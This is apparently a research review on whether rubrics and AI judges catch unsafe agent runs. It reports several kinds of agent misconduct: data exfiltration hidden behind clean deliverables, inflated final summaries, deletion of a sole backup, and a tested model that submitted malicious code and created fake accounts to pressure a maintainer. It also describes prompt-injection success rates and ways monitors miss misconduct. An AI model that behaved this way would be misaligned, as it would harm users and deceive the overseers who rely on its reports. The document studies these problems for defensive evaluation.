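To measure the share of unsafe runs that no criterion covers, someone would have to read many runs, find the unsafe ones without relying on a rubric, and then check which of them break a criterion. In most of the large studies of agent runs from 2026, researchers instead decided in advance what would count as unsafe and then counted it.

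### Unsafe runs with clean results

Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTS4D*, gave agents 328 office tasks, each with a planted attack. The attack was text meant to make the agent leak data or do other harm, placed where the agent might come across it, such as in an uploaded file, a web page or its stored memory. Five models in each of four harnesses attempted every task once, for a total of 6,560 runs. A program then searched the records for warning signals that the researchers had specified beforehand for each task. One signal was enough for a run to count as unsafe, even if the agent only attempted the forbidden act.

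By this measure, 4,461 runs (68%) were unsafe, and in 97% of those the agent still completed the user's task. Zhou and colleagues sorted the evidence of unsafe behavior in each of these runs by stage, from reading the input to delivering the result. In 818 of the unsafe runs (18%), they found no such evidence at the delivery stage. The agent completed the task in 810 of these 818 runs. In 649 of the 810, the evidence included tool use, contact with outside services or changes to stored data.

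A judge who reads only the finished work would have had no evidence of the unsafe behavior in those 818 runs. The storage agent could copy customer data to an outside server, then free two terabytes and deliver an accurate list of deletions. A rubric whose criteria describe only the result omits this failure. Even if the rubric forbids sending data outside, the judge needs the logs to apply that criterion.

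The 18% is probably a minimum, because such a judge could also overlook evidence that does appear in the result. The figure depends on stage labels that a rule-based program assigned and nobody has checked blind, so Zhou and colleagues use the labels only descriptively.

In *ADAPRA* (2026), Naik, Chari and colleagues found a similar pattern among data-science agents. A model listed 564 problems in the agents' work and marked 344 of them (61%) as visible only in the record of the agents' steps. Other problems appear only in the output. In one run, a wrong file path made every voice recording load as silence, and the agent's file of predictions labeled all 158,538 of them "unknown". The record of its steps showed no error.

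None of these results measure the share of unsafe behavior that the criteria miss. If an agent ignored the planted text but deleted the user's only backup for another reason, Zhou and colleagues' program would call the run safe unless one of its signals covered the deletion. The results also depend heavily on which attacks the designers chose. Among runs in which the agent encountered or recognized the attack, hidden instructions succeeded 99% of the time when they were in an add-on package of skills and 47% of the time when they were in an outside tool service.

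### How often judges choose "other"

Some rubrics include a residual category, such as "other failure", for problems that no other criterion covers. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) includes one in a list of 28 bad behaviors. The researchers were testing whether agents work better when a second model chooses among several proposed actions at every step. For 36 hard command-line tasks, a model judged each run twice, and the researchers averaged its answers.

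Without the selection method, the judge flagged "other agent failure" in 22% of all runs by K2-Horizon and 28% of all runs by Qwen3.6. Most of the 28 behaviors concern poor work, such as skipping tests.

Thirteen of the behaviors, including the residual category "other", came from earlier research, and Bhandari and colleagues wrote the remaining 15. The judge received the two groups separately, so the figures for "other" refer to failures outside the 12 named behaviors in the first group, not outside the whole list.

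This arrangement happens to test how well a residual category works. One of the 15 new items is claiming more in the final summary than the agent's checks had established, which nothing in the first group describes directly. When the judge had a criterion for this, it flagged 69% of the Qwen3.6 runs, but it had used "other" in only 28%, whatever the reason. So in at least 41% of the runs, the judge flagged overclaiming when it had a criterion for it but did not record it under "other". For K2-Horizon, the corresponding minimum is 6%.

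Part of the gap may exist because the judge counted some overclaiming as insufficient testing, which was in the first group, or because some of its flags are wrong. Still, the rate for a residual category probably understates omissions, because the judge must notice a problem that nobody has described and then decide that it fits no other category. A single "yes" also does not show how many unlisted failures a run contains.

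The two groups would also treat the lost backup differently. The first includes risky actions "without explicit approval", but the storage agent had an employee's approval. The second includes overwriting or deleting data without checking, so it would probably cover the deletion. The first group came from records of real software work, so basing a list on experience with agents doesn't guarantee that it will cover this case.

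### Matching set-aside behaviors to 17 criteria

Naik and colleagues report the highest coverage figure in these studies, 97.7%. They built a system in which one model reviews a data-science agent's work in progress, using criteria derived from earlier runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 187 attempts at prediction contests and listed 906 good and bad behaviors. The researchers kept 519 that matched the attempt's outcome, such as mistakes in low-scoring attempts, and the model grouped these into 17 criteria. They set aside the other 387, mostly because those came from attempts with middling scores.

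Naik and colleagues checked whether the set-aside behaviors contained anything new by asking the same model to match each one to a criterion or to none. It matched 378 of the 387 to a criterion, compared with 59 of 60 behaviors from the set it had used to write the criteria. Setting the 387 aside therefore seems to have left little out of the criteria.

But this check covered only behaviors that the model had already identified. The model had instructions to list two to six behaviors per attempt, preferably ones that had affected the score, and to consider topics such as validation and the integrity of the submitted file. The 17 criteria cover much the same topics. Any behavior that the model did not identify in any of the 187 attempts is missing from both the criteria and the behaviors used to test them.

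The model may also match too generously. When it grouped the behaviors, its counts added up to 423 of the 519, or 82%, but it later matched 98% of a sample from the same set. The counts came from a single response and may be imprecise, but the difference is a reason not to rely on the exact percentage.

The same paper also shows gaps in the 17 criteria. The model had read each attempt separately, so it couldn't detect when an agent's later attempts repeated its first. The researchers wrote two criteria by hand for failures of this kind. These two later accounted for 11% to 17% of all failed criteria. They were the only failed criteria in just 1% to 3% of the reviews that reported a failure, so without them the system would still have flagged nearly all of those reviews.

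The reviewing model also added 177 criteria for particular tasks over four sets of runs. When it could run code, 35% of its additions on the easier tasks checked whether the predictions looked plausible, for example whether they varied as much as the real values, compared with 3% when it could only read files. Similarly, a reviewer of the storage agent who can query the backup system will probably think of different criteria from one who sees only folder names.

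Naik and colleagues also compared their 17 criteria with a set that experts had written by hand. Five of the 17 had no counterpart in the experts' set, including one about investigating suspiciously good scores. By the model's counts, those five cover 79 of the 423 grouped behaviors, or 19%. This is perhaps the closest figure in these studies to a measure of how much a hand-written rubric leaves out. However, it counts good behaviors as well as bad ones, and it comes from work where the main concern was accurate predictions. It also excludes anything that both the experts and the model missed.

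### Three lists of risks

People who build safety tests for agents usually start with a list of risks, and their lists differ widely. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) classifies unsafe runs by 8 sources of risk, 14 kinds of failure and 10 kinds of harm. *ACTBENCH* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2027) uses 15 risky behaviors for office agents under attack. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 13 kinds of hazard, and its agents handle kitchen and laboratory equipment as well as software. This table gives the closest entry in each list, with a dash where nothing fits.

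| Conduct | Li and colleagues | Yao and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking private data | Unauthorized information disclosure | Data exfiltration; credential exposure | Four entries, such as medical data |
| Deleting data permanently | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action | Unauthorized command execution, if nobody approved it | Irreversible digital asset deletion |
| Reporting unfinished work as done | Inaccurate, misleading or unverified information | False reporting | – |
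| Using up computing resources | Inefficient or wasteful execution | Resource exhaustion | – |
| Combining permissions to exceed a limit | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action | Permission chaining | – |
| Burning or cutting someone | Physical and health harm | – | Thermal injuries; lacerations |
| Skipping a required safety check | Procedural deviation or inaction | – | Omission of required safety checks |
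| Allocating resources unfairly | Fairness, equity and allocative harm | – | – |

Li and colleagues have an entry for every row, partly because their entries are broad. One of them, "Unconfirmed or over-privileged action", fits two rows and would fit many more. Yao and colleagues are more specific about how agents misuse software, and Sun and colleagues are more specific about physical accidents.

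Two of the lists could have helped the storage company. Li and colleagues' definition of an over-privileged action mentions high-stakes operations without safeguards "(e.g., verification or backups)", and Sun and colleagues list irreversible deletion. Yao and colleagues' entries depend on what the task authorized, so an employee's approval might have been enough to satisfy them. Checking a few published lists for missing criteria takes only an afternoon.

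Five of Sun and colleagues' 13 kinds of hazard (38%) are injuries or damage to physical equipment, and they make up 551 of the 1,139 runs (48%). Yao and colleagues' list of 15 office behaviors includes none of them, so using it as a rubric would leave at least 48% of these runs uncovered. This gap mostly reflects the difference between the two settings, since office agents rarely cause physical harm. A company therefore has to judge a list against the tools its own agent can use.

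None of the three benchmarks can be used to measure how much unsafe behavior its list misses, because its runs were created or selected to fit the list. Li and colleagues generated each unsafe run from a chosen combination of entries, and Yao and colleagues built each attack around one of the 15 behaviors. Sun and colleagues took scenarios from existing datasets and discarded those that fitted no category. The discarded scenarios would be the most useful for finding out what the list omits. Later checks reduced the scenarios from 1,725 to 1,139, but this reduction doesn't measure what the list omits, because some were removed for other reasons, including implausible runs and unresolved disagreements about labels.

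### Reviewing runs without a list

A reviewer who asks whether anything went wrong could notice failures that no list includes. Li and colleagues come close to comparing this approach with the use of a list, because they asked models two questions about the same runs. The first question asked only whether the agent had done anything unsafe, with no list of risks. GPT-5.4 correctly flagged 87.1% of the 497 unsafe runs. For the second question, it received the list and had to choose one source, one kind of failure and one harm. It chose the right source in 33.6% of cases, the right harm in 30.2% and the right kind of failure in only 13.5%.

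The models often noticed a problem but described it too broadly. In one run, the agent chose a malicious tool, and all four models called the run unsafe without identifying this failure. Some of the labels are also debatable, since three people who labeled 50 of the unsafe runs agreed with the official label only 67% of the time. Choosing the best of 14 labels is harder than answering yes or no to each, so the 13.5% doesn't mean that a rubric with these entries would catch so few runs.

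The general question also produced many false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5.4 flagged about 40% of the 503 safe runs. If each false alarm took 10 minutes to review at $100 an hour, the same rate over a million safe runs would cost about $6.7 million. The rate should be much lower in ordinary work, because Li and colleagues built safe runs as counterparts of unsafe ones, often with the danger still present but handled properly. Still, the false alarms show why a company can't just replace its rubric with one general question.

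Judges may also react to alarming words more than to danger. Sun and colleagues asked models to stop an agent before it did harm, then repeated the test after replacing the hazard vocabulary with neutral wording. The leading closed models could still follow what was happening, but the open models largely lost their ability to detect the risk. The storage company's backup is a hard case because an old folder with an ordinary name contains no alarming words.

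These studies do not measure what share of unsafe behavior the criteria miss either. Every unsafe run in Li and colleagues' benchmark came from an entry on their list, so asking the general question could not reveal anything outside it. A direct comparison would need people to review real runs, including runs the rubric had passed, without seeing the rubric, and only then check their findings against the criteria.

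### Malicious code and fake accounts

One real incident shows how specific and broad criteria can differ. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm resulted.

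A specific criterion for the code would have been easy to write, such as "the agent attacks only the systems named in the task", and Li and colleagues' list includes malicious executables. The fake accounts are harder to classify because none of the three lists has an entry for inventing people to influence someone, although misleading information comes close. Zhou and colleagues list impersonating an authority, but as a trick that attackers use on the agent.

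A rubric based on these lists could still have flagged the run because of the code. The incident would then count as covered in a tally of runs, even though the rubric has no criterion for fake accounts. That gap would matter if another agent used fake accounts to push through a harmless change, because nothing else in the run would trigger a flag.

The run might have passed the broad criterion "the agent causes no serious harm", since no harm resulted, but it would have failed "the agent does not attempt serious harm" and "the agent deceives nobody outside the test". Anthropic's October report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", so a general honesty criterion would also apply.

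Some evidence suggests that a model could have applied such a criterion. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often. But when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. A second model acting as judge might therefore have recognized the problem even though the agent went ahead. The judge would, however, have had to find the attack in a long record, which is harder than answering a direct question about it.

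These criteria are also much easier to write now than they were before July. A rule against fake accounts seems obvious once people know about the fake accounts, and so does a rule about sole copies after the storage company has lost its database. Anyone writing a rubric beforehand had to choose among a great many possible failures, most of which never happened.

A fairer test would use only criteria that existed before the incident. Li and colleagues' paper first appeared in April 2026, which is early enough, but a reader who knows what happened may still stretch "misleading information" to include fake accounts. A better test would give the old list to people who haven't heard of the incident, mix the incident's record with those of other runs, and ask which criteria each run violates.

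## Comparisons of model-written and human-written rubrics

A language model can write a rubric far more cheaply than an expert can, but it may leave out criteria that the expert would have included. Researchers usually measure this with rubric recall, the fraction of criteria in a rubric by human experts that the model's rubric also contains. Recall doesn't measure the fraction of unsafe runs that a rubric would catch, and nearly all the comparisons so far concern written answers instead of agents.

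### Recall and judging accuracy in RubricBench

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in March, uses 1,147 pairs of answers selected from existing datasets in which people had marked the better answer. Two experts independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the resulting rubrics have 4 to 6 criteria. The researchers then compared them with rubrics that models wrote using five published methods.

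| Method | Criteria per rubric | Rubric recall | Model's criteria with no human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

Even the best method, CheckEval, missed nearly half of the human criteria, although its rubrics were about three times as long. It probably did best because it starts from broad criteria that people chose.

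A missing criterion matters only if it changes verdicts, so seven models also had to pick the better answer in each pair. They were right 47% to 60% of the time with rubrics they had written themselves and 73% to 85% of the time with the human rubrics. Guessing would give 50%. Each model gained between 22 and 28 points from the human rubrics. Two human annotators showed a similar difference on 100 of the pairs. They were right 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini, so the models' weakness as judges can't explain most of the gap.

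Sampling more rubrics from the model did not close the gap with human-written rubrics. Going from 4 rubrics to 32 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human-written criteria and 85.3% with eight. Either the extra model-written rubrics had the same omissions, or their poor criteria outweighed the useful new ones.

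Model-written rubrics did worst on the roughly 80 pairs about safety. Judges using them chose the better answer in 25% to 39% of these pairs, compared with 89% to 95% for judges using human-written rubrics. Accuracy that far below chance means the model-written rubrics systematically favored the worse answer. In one case, a user asked for a lurid description of a celebrity's body. The human-written rubric required a refusal, but the model had turned the user's demands into criteria, so a refusal failed them.

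### An impossible request

Another example from Zhang and colleagues shows how a rubric can penalize honesty. A user asks for Java code that converts any query in SQL, the standard database language, into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The user wants the code to "handle all the cases", which is not realistic. The human-written rubric requires the answer to admit this, state which queries it supports and implement those. The model-written rubric requires the code to handle all the cases, using a specific software library and programming pattern that the user didn't mention.

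One answer offers a crude partial converter and claims that it handles everything. The other explains that a full converter isn't feasible and provides a converter for a limited set of queries. The first answer passes under the model's rubric and the second fails as incomplete, while the human rubric gives the opposite result.

The model's rubric omits a criterion about feasibility and includes one that no honest answer can satisfy. Adding the missing criterion would help, but the honest answer would still lose points for being incomplete. The storage company's rubric has a similar fault. An agent that can't free two terabytes without deleting something important should stop and report this, but it would lose 3 points for doing so.

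*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests for this fault more widely, using 169 impossible tasks, each with a list of claims an answer may and may not make. On 45 selected tasks, the researchers tried answers designed to exploit the model-written rubrics. These attacks succeeded at least 36% of the time against every model's rubrics, but never against rubrics that followed the lists of permitted claims. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on how the researchers set up the final check. With the same attacks and scores, the rate for one model's rubrics was 33%, 67% or 76% under different setups.

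### Hard pairs and a consensus reference

RubricBench probably exaggerates how badly model-written rubrics do on ordinary requests, because it selected for complex requests, for pairs of answers in which the worse one was longer, better formatted or more confident, and for pairs whose reasoning contained hidden errors. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rubrics Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote directly from the request picked the better answer in 90% of safety pairs from another benchmark, RM-Bench.

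The safety result also varies between studies that use RubricBench. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 50% for Gemini 3 Flash with its own rubrics, which is no better than guessing, while Zhang and colleagues had measured 25% to 29% for the same model. The below-chance scores must therefore depend partly on how researchers ask for the rubric and apply it.

The human reference can also be incomplete. The senior reviewer kept only criteria that reflected a consensus, so a danger that only one of the two experts noticed could be left out. A model's criterion with no counterpart in the reference counts as a "hallucination", even if it names something that both experts forgot, as human reviewers often do. Another model rated how necessary a sample of criteria were, and it gave the lowest rating to 18% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones.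 If that sample is typical, most of the criteria without a human counterpart were at least loosely relevant.

Recall also depends on what counts as a match. In RubricBench, two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written and physician-written rubrics for medical questions. The overall similarity score, which combines recall with a corresponding measure for unmatched criteria, was about 0.5 under one definition of a match and as low as 0.1 under another. The gain in judging accuracy is stronger evidence than recall because it doesn't depend on matching. But it reflects harmful criteria, like the one in the SQL rubric, as well as missing ones.

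### Generating criteria and choosing among them

*The Coverage Selection Gap: Ranking, Not Generation, Limits LLM Rubric Construction* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, November 2026) attributes the problem to how LLMs rank criteria rather than how they generate them. The study covered due diligence, the checks a company makes before buying another company or choosing a supplier. Each task came with 5 to 17 documents and an expert rubric of 58 to 73 criteria.

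GPT-5.6-sol first proposed criteria freely in four separate runs. It then went through the contracts clause by clause, followed each person or company across the documents, and checked individual facts. A further step restored details such as dates and amounts. The resulting pools had 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task and together contained 87.6% of the expert criteria.

Applying 400 criteria is impractical, so the researchers ranked the candidates automatically and kept the top-ranked ones. To find out how much recall a better selection could achieve, they also ranked the same candidates with access to the expert rubric. The table gives the recall of each selection.

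| Criteria kept | Automatic ranking | Ranking with the expert rubric in view |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

With 60 criteria, the automatic ranking lost more than half of what the model had found. It placed candidates higher when they resembled their five nearest neighbors in the pool, so variations on a common idea filled the top of the list. If the model had generated only one criterion about the storage company's sole backup, that criterion would probably have ranked near the bottom.

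This simple ranking rule accounts for part of the gap. A single ordinary request to the same model, with no ranking, produced rubrics that covered 78% of the expert criteria, more than the top 200 ranked candidates did. Choosing good candidates may still be difficult, since having a model prune the pool gave worse results than leaving it alone.

The evidence comes from only four test tasks with 248 expert criteria in total. The same model wrote the candidate criteria and decided which ones matched, and no person checked its decisions. The researchers had also used expert rubrics from 16 similar tasks to develop their procedure, so the high recall depends partly on earlier human work. Even so, 31 of the 248 expert criteria were missing from the pools.

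These results are compatible with RubricBench because the models there saw only a request and had to guess what experts would care about, whereas the due diligence documents contained much of what the experts wanted checked, such as a contract's total value of $43.2 million. Both studies also found that generating more in the same way helps little. In Karkehabadi and colleagues' study, more candidates from existing searches raised recall by at most 1.5 points, while each new way of searching added 6 to 10. The storage company should therefore give the model its backup schedule and its cloud provider's manual as well as the task description.

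The company could also avoid the choice by keeping all the candidates, but false alarms would make this expensive. Suppose each failed criterion raises a flag and the judge wrongly fails a criterion 0.1% of the time. With 400 criteria and independent errors, about 33% of safe runs would raise at least one flag (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰). At an error rate of 1%, about 98% would.

### Newer models and edited answers

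In October 2026, Skalnes and colleagues tested rubrics written by three newer models, Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, on 105 questions from HealthBench. Besides matching criteria, they had a model edit each answer as little as possible to satisfy every criterion in one rubric. They then counted how many of the other rubric's previously failed criteria the edited answer met.

Editing answers until they satisfied all of Qwen's criteria did not improve their scores on the physicians' rubrics. Doing the same with Opus 5's criteria produced a small but statistically significant improvement. An answer can therefore meet every criterion a recent model wrote and still fail most of the physicians' criteria that it failed before. Editing answers to satisfy the physicians' rubrics did not reliably raise their scores on the models' rubrics either, so each set of rubrics includes criteria that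 the other omits.

By contrast, answers edited to fail every criterion in one rubric also did much worse on the other. Skalnes and colleagues conclude that model-written rubrics are more useful for detecting a decline in quality than as a target for improvement. This is encouraging for monitoring, but an answer that fails every criterion is bad in many ways, so the result may not hold for a run with only one mistake, like the one that lost the storage company's database.

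### Examples from similar questions

Giving the model human rubrics for similar questions reduces omissions. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested this by giving a small model, Qwen3-14B, up to 20 physician-written rubrics as examples. At one similarity threshold, the share of physicians' criteria that the model missed fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of its own criteria without a counterpart fell from 56% to 42%, though its criteria were also more repetitive. At a looser threshold, the model with examples missed only 2% of the physicians' criteria, so the improvement is more informative than either miss rate.

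In one question, a woman in labor at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. Without examples, the model wrote sensible but general criteria about urgency and transfer to a hospital. The physicians had also asked for specific advice, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first, and penalized maneuvers that a woman in labor can't perform on herself. With examples, the model wrote more detailed criteria about preparing for the transfer, but it also added one about having a birth plan, even though the woman was already in labor.

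The physicians' rubric also has faults. It gives points for suggesting light pressure in prolonged labor but takes points away for suggesting light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. A model that reproduced this rubric perfectly would have the same fault in its own rubric.

### Repairing a rubric before use

Two recent systems look for gaps in a draft rubric by writing bad answers it might accept. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) starts with five drafts and keeps the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. It then adds criteria in several steps and removes misleading ones.

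They measured how closely the generated rubric and an expert rubric agreed in ranking eight models' answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Averaged over four benchmarks, agreement was 0.428, 9% higher than the 0.393 for the best alternative. In the first round, writing bad answers and turning their flaws into criteria raised agreement from 0.362 to 0.388, while borrowing criteria from the other drafts and checking the rubric against the request added nothing on average.

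The system in *Rubric Armor* goes further by requiring proof of each gap in the rubric. An attacker model writes a poor answer that satisfies every criterion. A judge confirms the flaw, and another model revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. After up to seven rounds, accuracy over nine sets of answer pairs rose from 70.1% to 77.1%, about 3 points above the best competing method. When the attacker only described possible flaws without writing an answer, accuracy reached only 71.7%. The rubrics barely grew, so most of the gain came from improving the criteria rather than adding more.

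Both systems also produced better results in training. A model trained on Rubricon's rubrics scored 4.5% higher on physicians' criteria than one trained with the strongest alternative, and RubricArmor led in 13 of 15 comparisons. But neither system was tested on agents, and Rubricon scored only 59.8% on RubricBench, well below what judges score with human-written rubrics.

The storage company could likewise have a model look for harmful runs with perfect scores, and the model might identify the lost backup. In RubricArmor, however, the same underlying model attacks, confirms and repairs, so a danger it misses can go undetected in every round. A different model or a database administrator would be a better choice for at least one of those jobs.

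### Learning from human preferences

*Support Vector Rubrics* describes a system that nearly closed the gap between model-written and human-written rubrics in RubricBench. The system learned from 36,591 pairs of answers labeled with which one was preferred. It built a bank of about 1,000 criteria and chose six for each request. Its accuracy was 82.8% overall, compared with 83.1% for the human rubrics, but on safety it remained behind, at 83.8% compared with 92.5%. When the researchers gave the six criteria equal weight, overall accuracy fell to 64.3%. Much of the gain therefore came from weighting the criteria by importance.

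The comparison somewhat favors this system because RubricBench took some of its pairs from the dataset the system was trained on. The researchers removed overlapping text, but the criteria may still reflect the preferences of the people who labeled that dataset.

The learned and human rubrics failed on mostly different pairs. Only the learned rubrics were right on 152 pairs, only the human rubrics were right on 155, and both were wrong on 42. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 33, so the errors overlapped only a little more than chance would predict. A perfect way of choosing between the two would have been right 96% of the time. In one failure, a human rubric rewarded an email for completeness although it included things the user hadn't asked for. In another, the learned rubric had no criterion for whether the answer did the requested task at all.

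### People and models writing rubrics together

Combining human and model criteria looks promising, but nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment on how to do it. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics, and they expect this to save a lot of time, though they did not measure the savings. They call the best way to divide the work between experts and models an open question. Starting with human criteria may work well, since the method with the highest recall in RubricBench did so.

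Reviewers may concentrate on the criteria already in front of them, so it seems safer for the expert to list the dangers first and only then check the model's list for additions. An experiment could compare this approach with editing the model's draft and with writing alone, recording how many hours each group spends and how many dangers from a separately compiled list it covers.

### Whether different models leave out the same criteria

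Low recall means that a model omits criteria that human experts include, but different models may not omit the same ones. Two models that each cover half of an expert's rubric could miss the same half, in which case the second adds no coverage, or they could miss opposite halves and together cover the whole rubric.

GER-Eval, a study described in the survey by Chen and colleagues, found that rubrics were consistent within a model but fragmented across models. This suggests that a second model's list would differ from the first, but the lists could differ only in wording or minor criteria and both still omit something important, such as the storage company's backup.

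## Measurements of shared errors between models

Nobody appears to have measured how often different models leave the same danger out of a rubric. The closest evidence concerns programs that fail on the same input, models that choose the same wrong answer, and judges that give the same wrong verdict. In each case, these errors coincide far more often than they would by chance.

### Programs that fail together

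Engineers of critical systems sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions at once and use the majority output. This works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

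Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while the published statistics imply that this would have happened on about 126 if the programs had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs, and one of these closely resembles an omission in a rubric. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two can lie in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson do not attribute the common faults to the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment, or to the programmers having been taught together, since the common faults in their preliminary analysis all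 appeared in programs from both universities.

Some supporters of the technique criticized the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers and got a similar result. They used different agents, models and programming languages to obtain 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. They traced many of these joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

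Voting still reduced failures considerably, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reported a smaller gain across twelve models and 224 programming problems. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. That share was below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt, so a company that wants a second rubric would probably do better to ask a different model than to reword its request.

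Merging rubrics is less prone to omissions than voting, because an item such as the backup is left out only if every author misses it.

### Dangers that are hard for everyone

As the inspections of requirements documents suggested, people who work separately can still fail on the same parts of a job if some parts are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) illustrates this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses the coins separately, each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, only because they share the same condition.

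The same reasoning applies to rubric authors and hazards, meaning ways in which the agent could do harm. Let p be the probability that an author omits a particular hazard. For two authors with the same values of p, who work independently:

share of hazards both omit = (average p)² + variance of p

The two authors' omissions are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning every hazard is equally easy to overlook. Suppose instead that each author has a 50% chance of omitting each hazard in one half of the list and a 10% chance for each hazard in the other half, for an average of 30%. Three authors would then all omit, on average, (0.5³ + 0.1³)/2 = 6.3% of the hazards.

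| Authors | Hazards that all of them omit | The same if p were 0.3 for every hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 13% | 9% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Almost all the hazards that three authors leave out come from the harder half. These imaginary authors have no training or sources in common, so finding that models omit the same hazards would not prove that models have a special blind spot, because the hazards might be hard for people too. A human author can add hazards that only models miss, but may do little about those that almost everyone overlooks.

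Authors with different weaknesses can do better than the formula suggests. A later paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extends the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods, which are less likely to fail together. Suppose a database administrator omits each hazard in the first half of the list with probability 0.1 and each hazard in the second half with probability 0.5, while a privacy lawyer does the reverse. The expected share of hazards that both omit is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, which is lower than the 13% for two authors who find the same things hard and the 9% in the last column.

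### Wrong answers that models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

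Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues took these factors into account. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

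Part of this agreement probably reflects the questions, because some wrong answers are tempting. Shared errors can still distort a judge's evaluations. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models looked better than they were, because the key contained some of the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. It has this form:

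similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would give the same answer to 82% of the questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer.

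Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the free-form answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A company that replaces an old judge with a better one may therefore get fewer errors overall, but its agent may share a larger fraction of those that remain.

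### How many judges a panel is worth

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as a given panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates it with a formula from survey sampling:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same items. Ten judges count as ten when r = 0 but only as one when r = 1.

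Kohli tested nine models from seven companies. Each model read pairs of short texts and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The official answer to each of the 1,000 items was the one that most of 100 people had given. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. An unlimited number of models with this correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent ones.

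The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation, nine independent judges with the same error patterns reached about 94%. Using judges from different companies helped little, since each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from two companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

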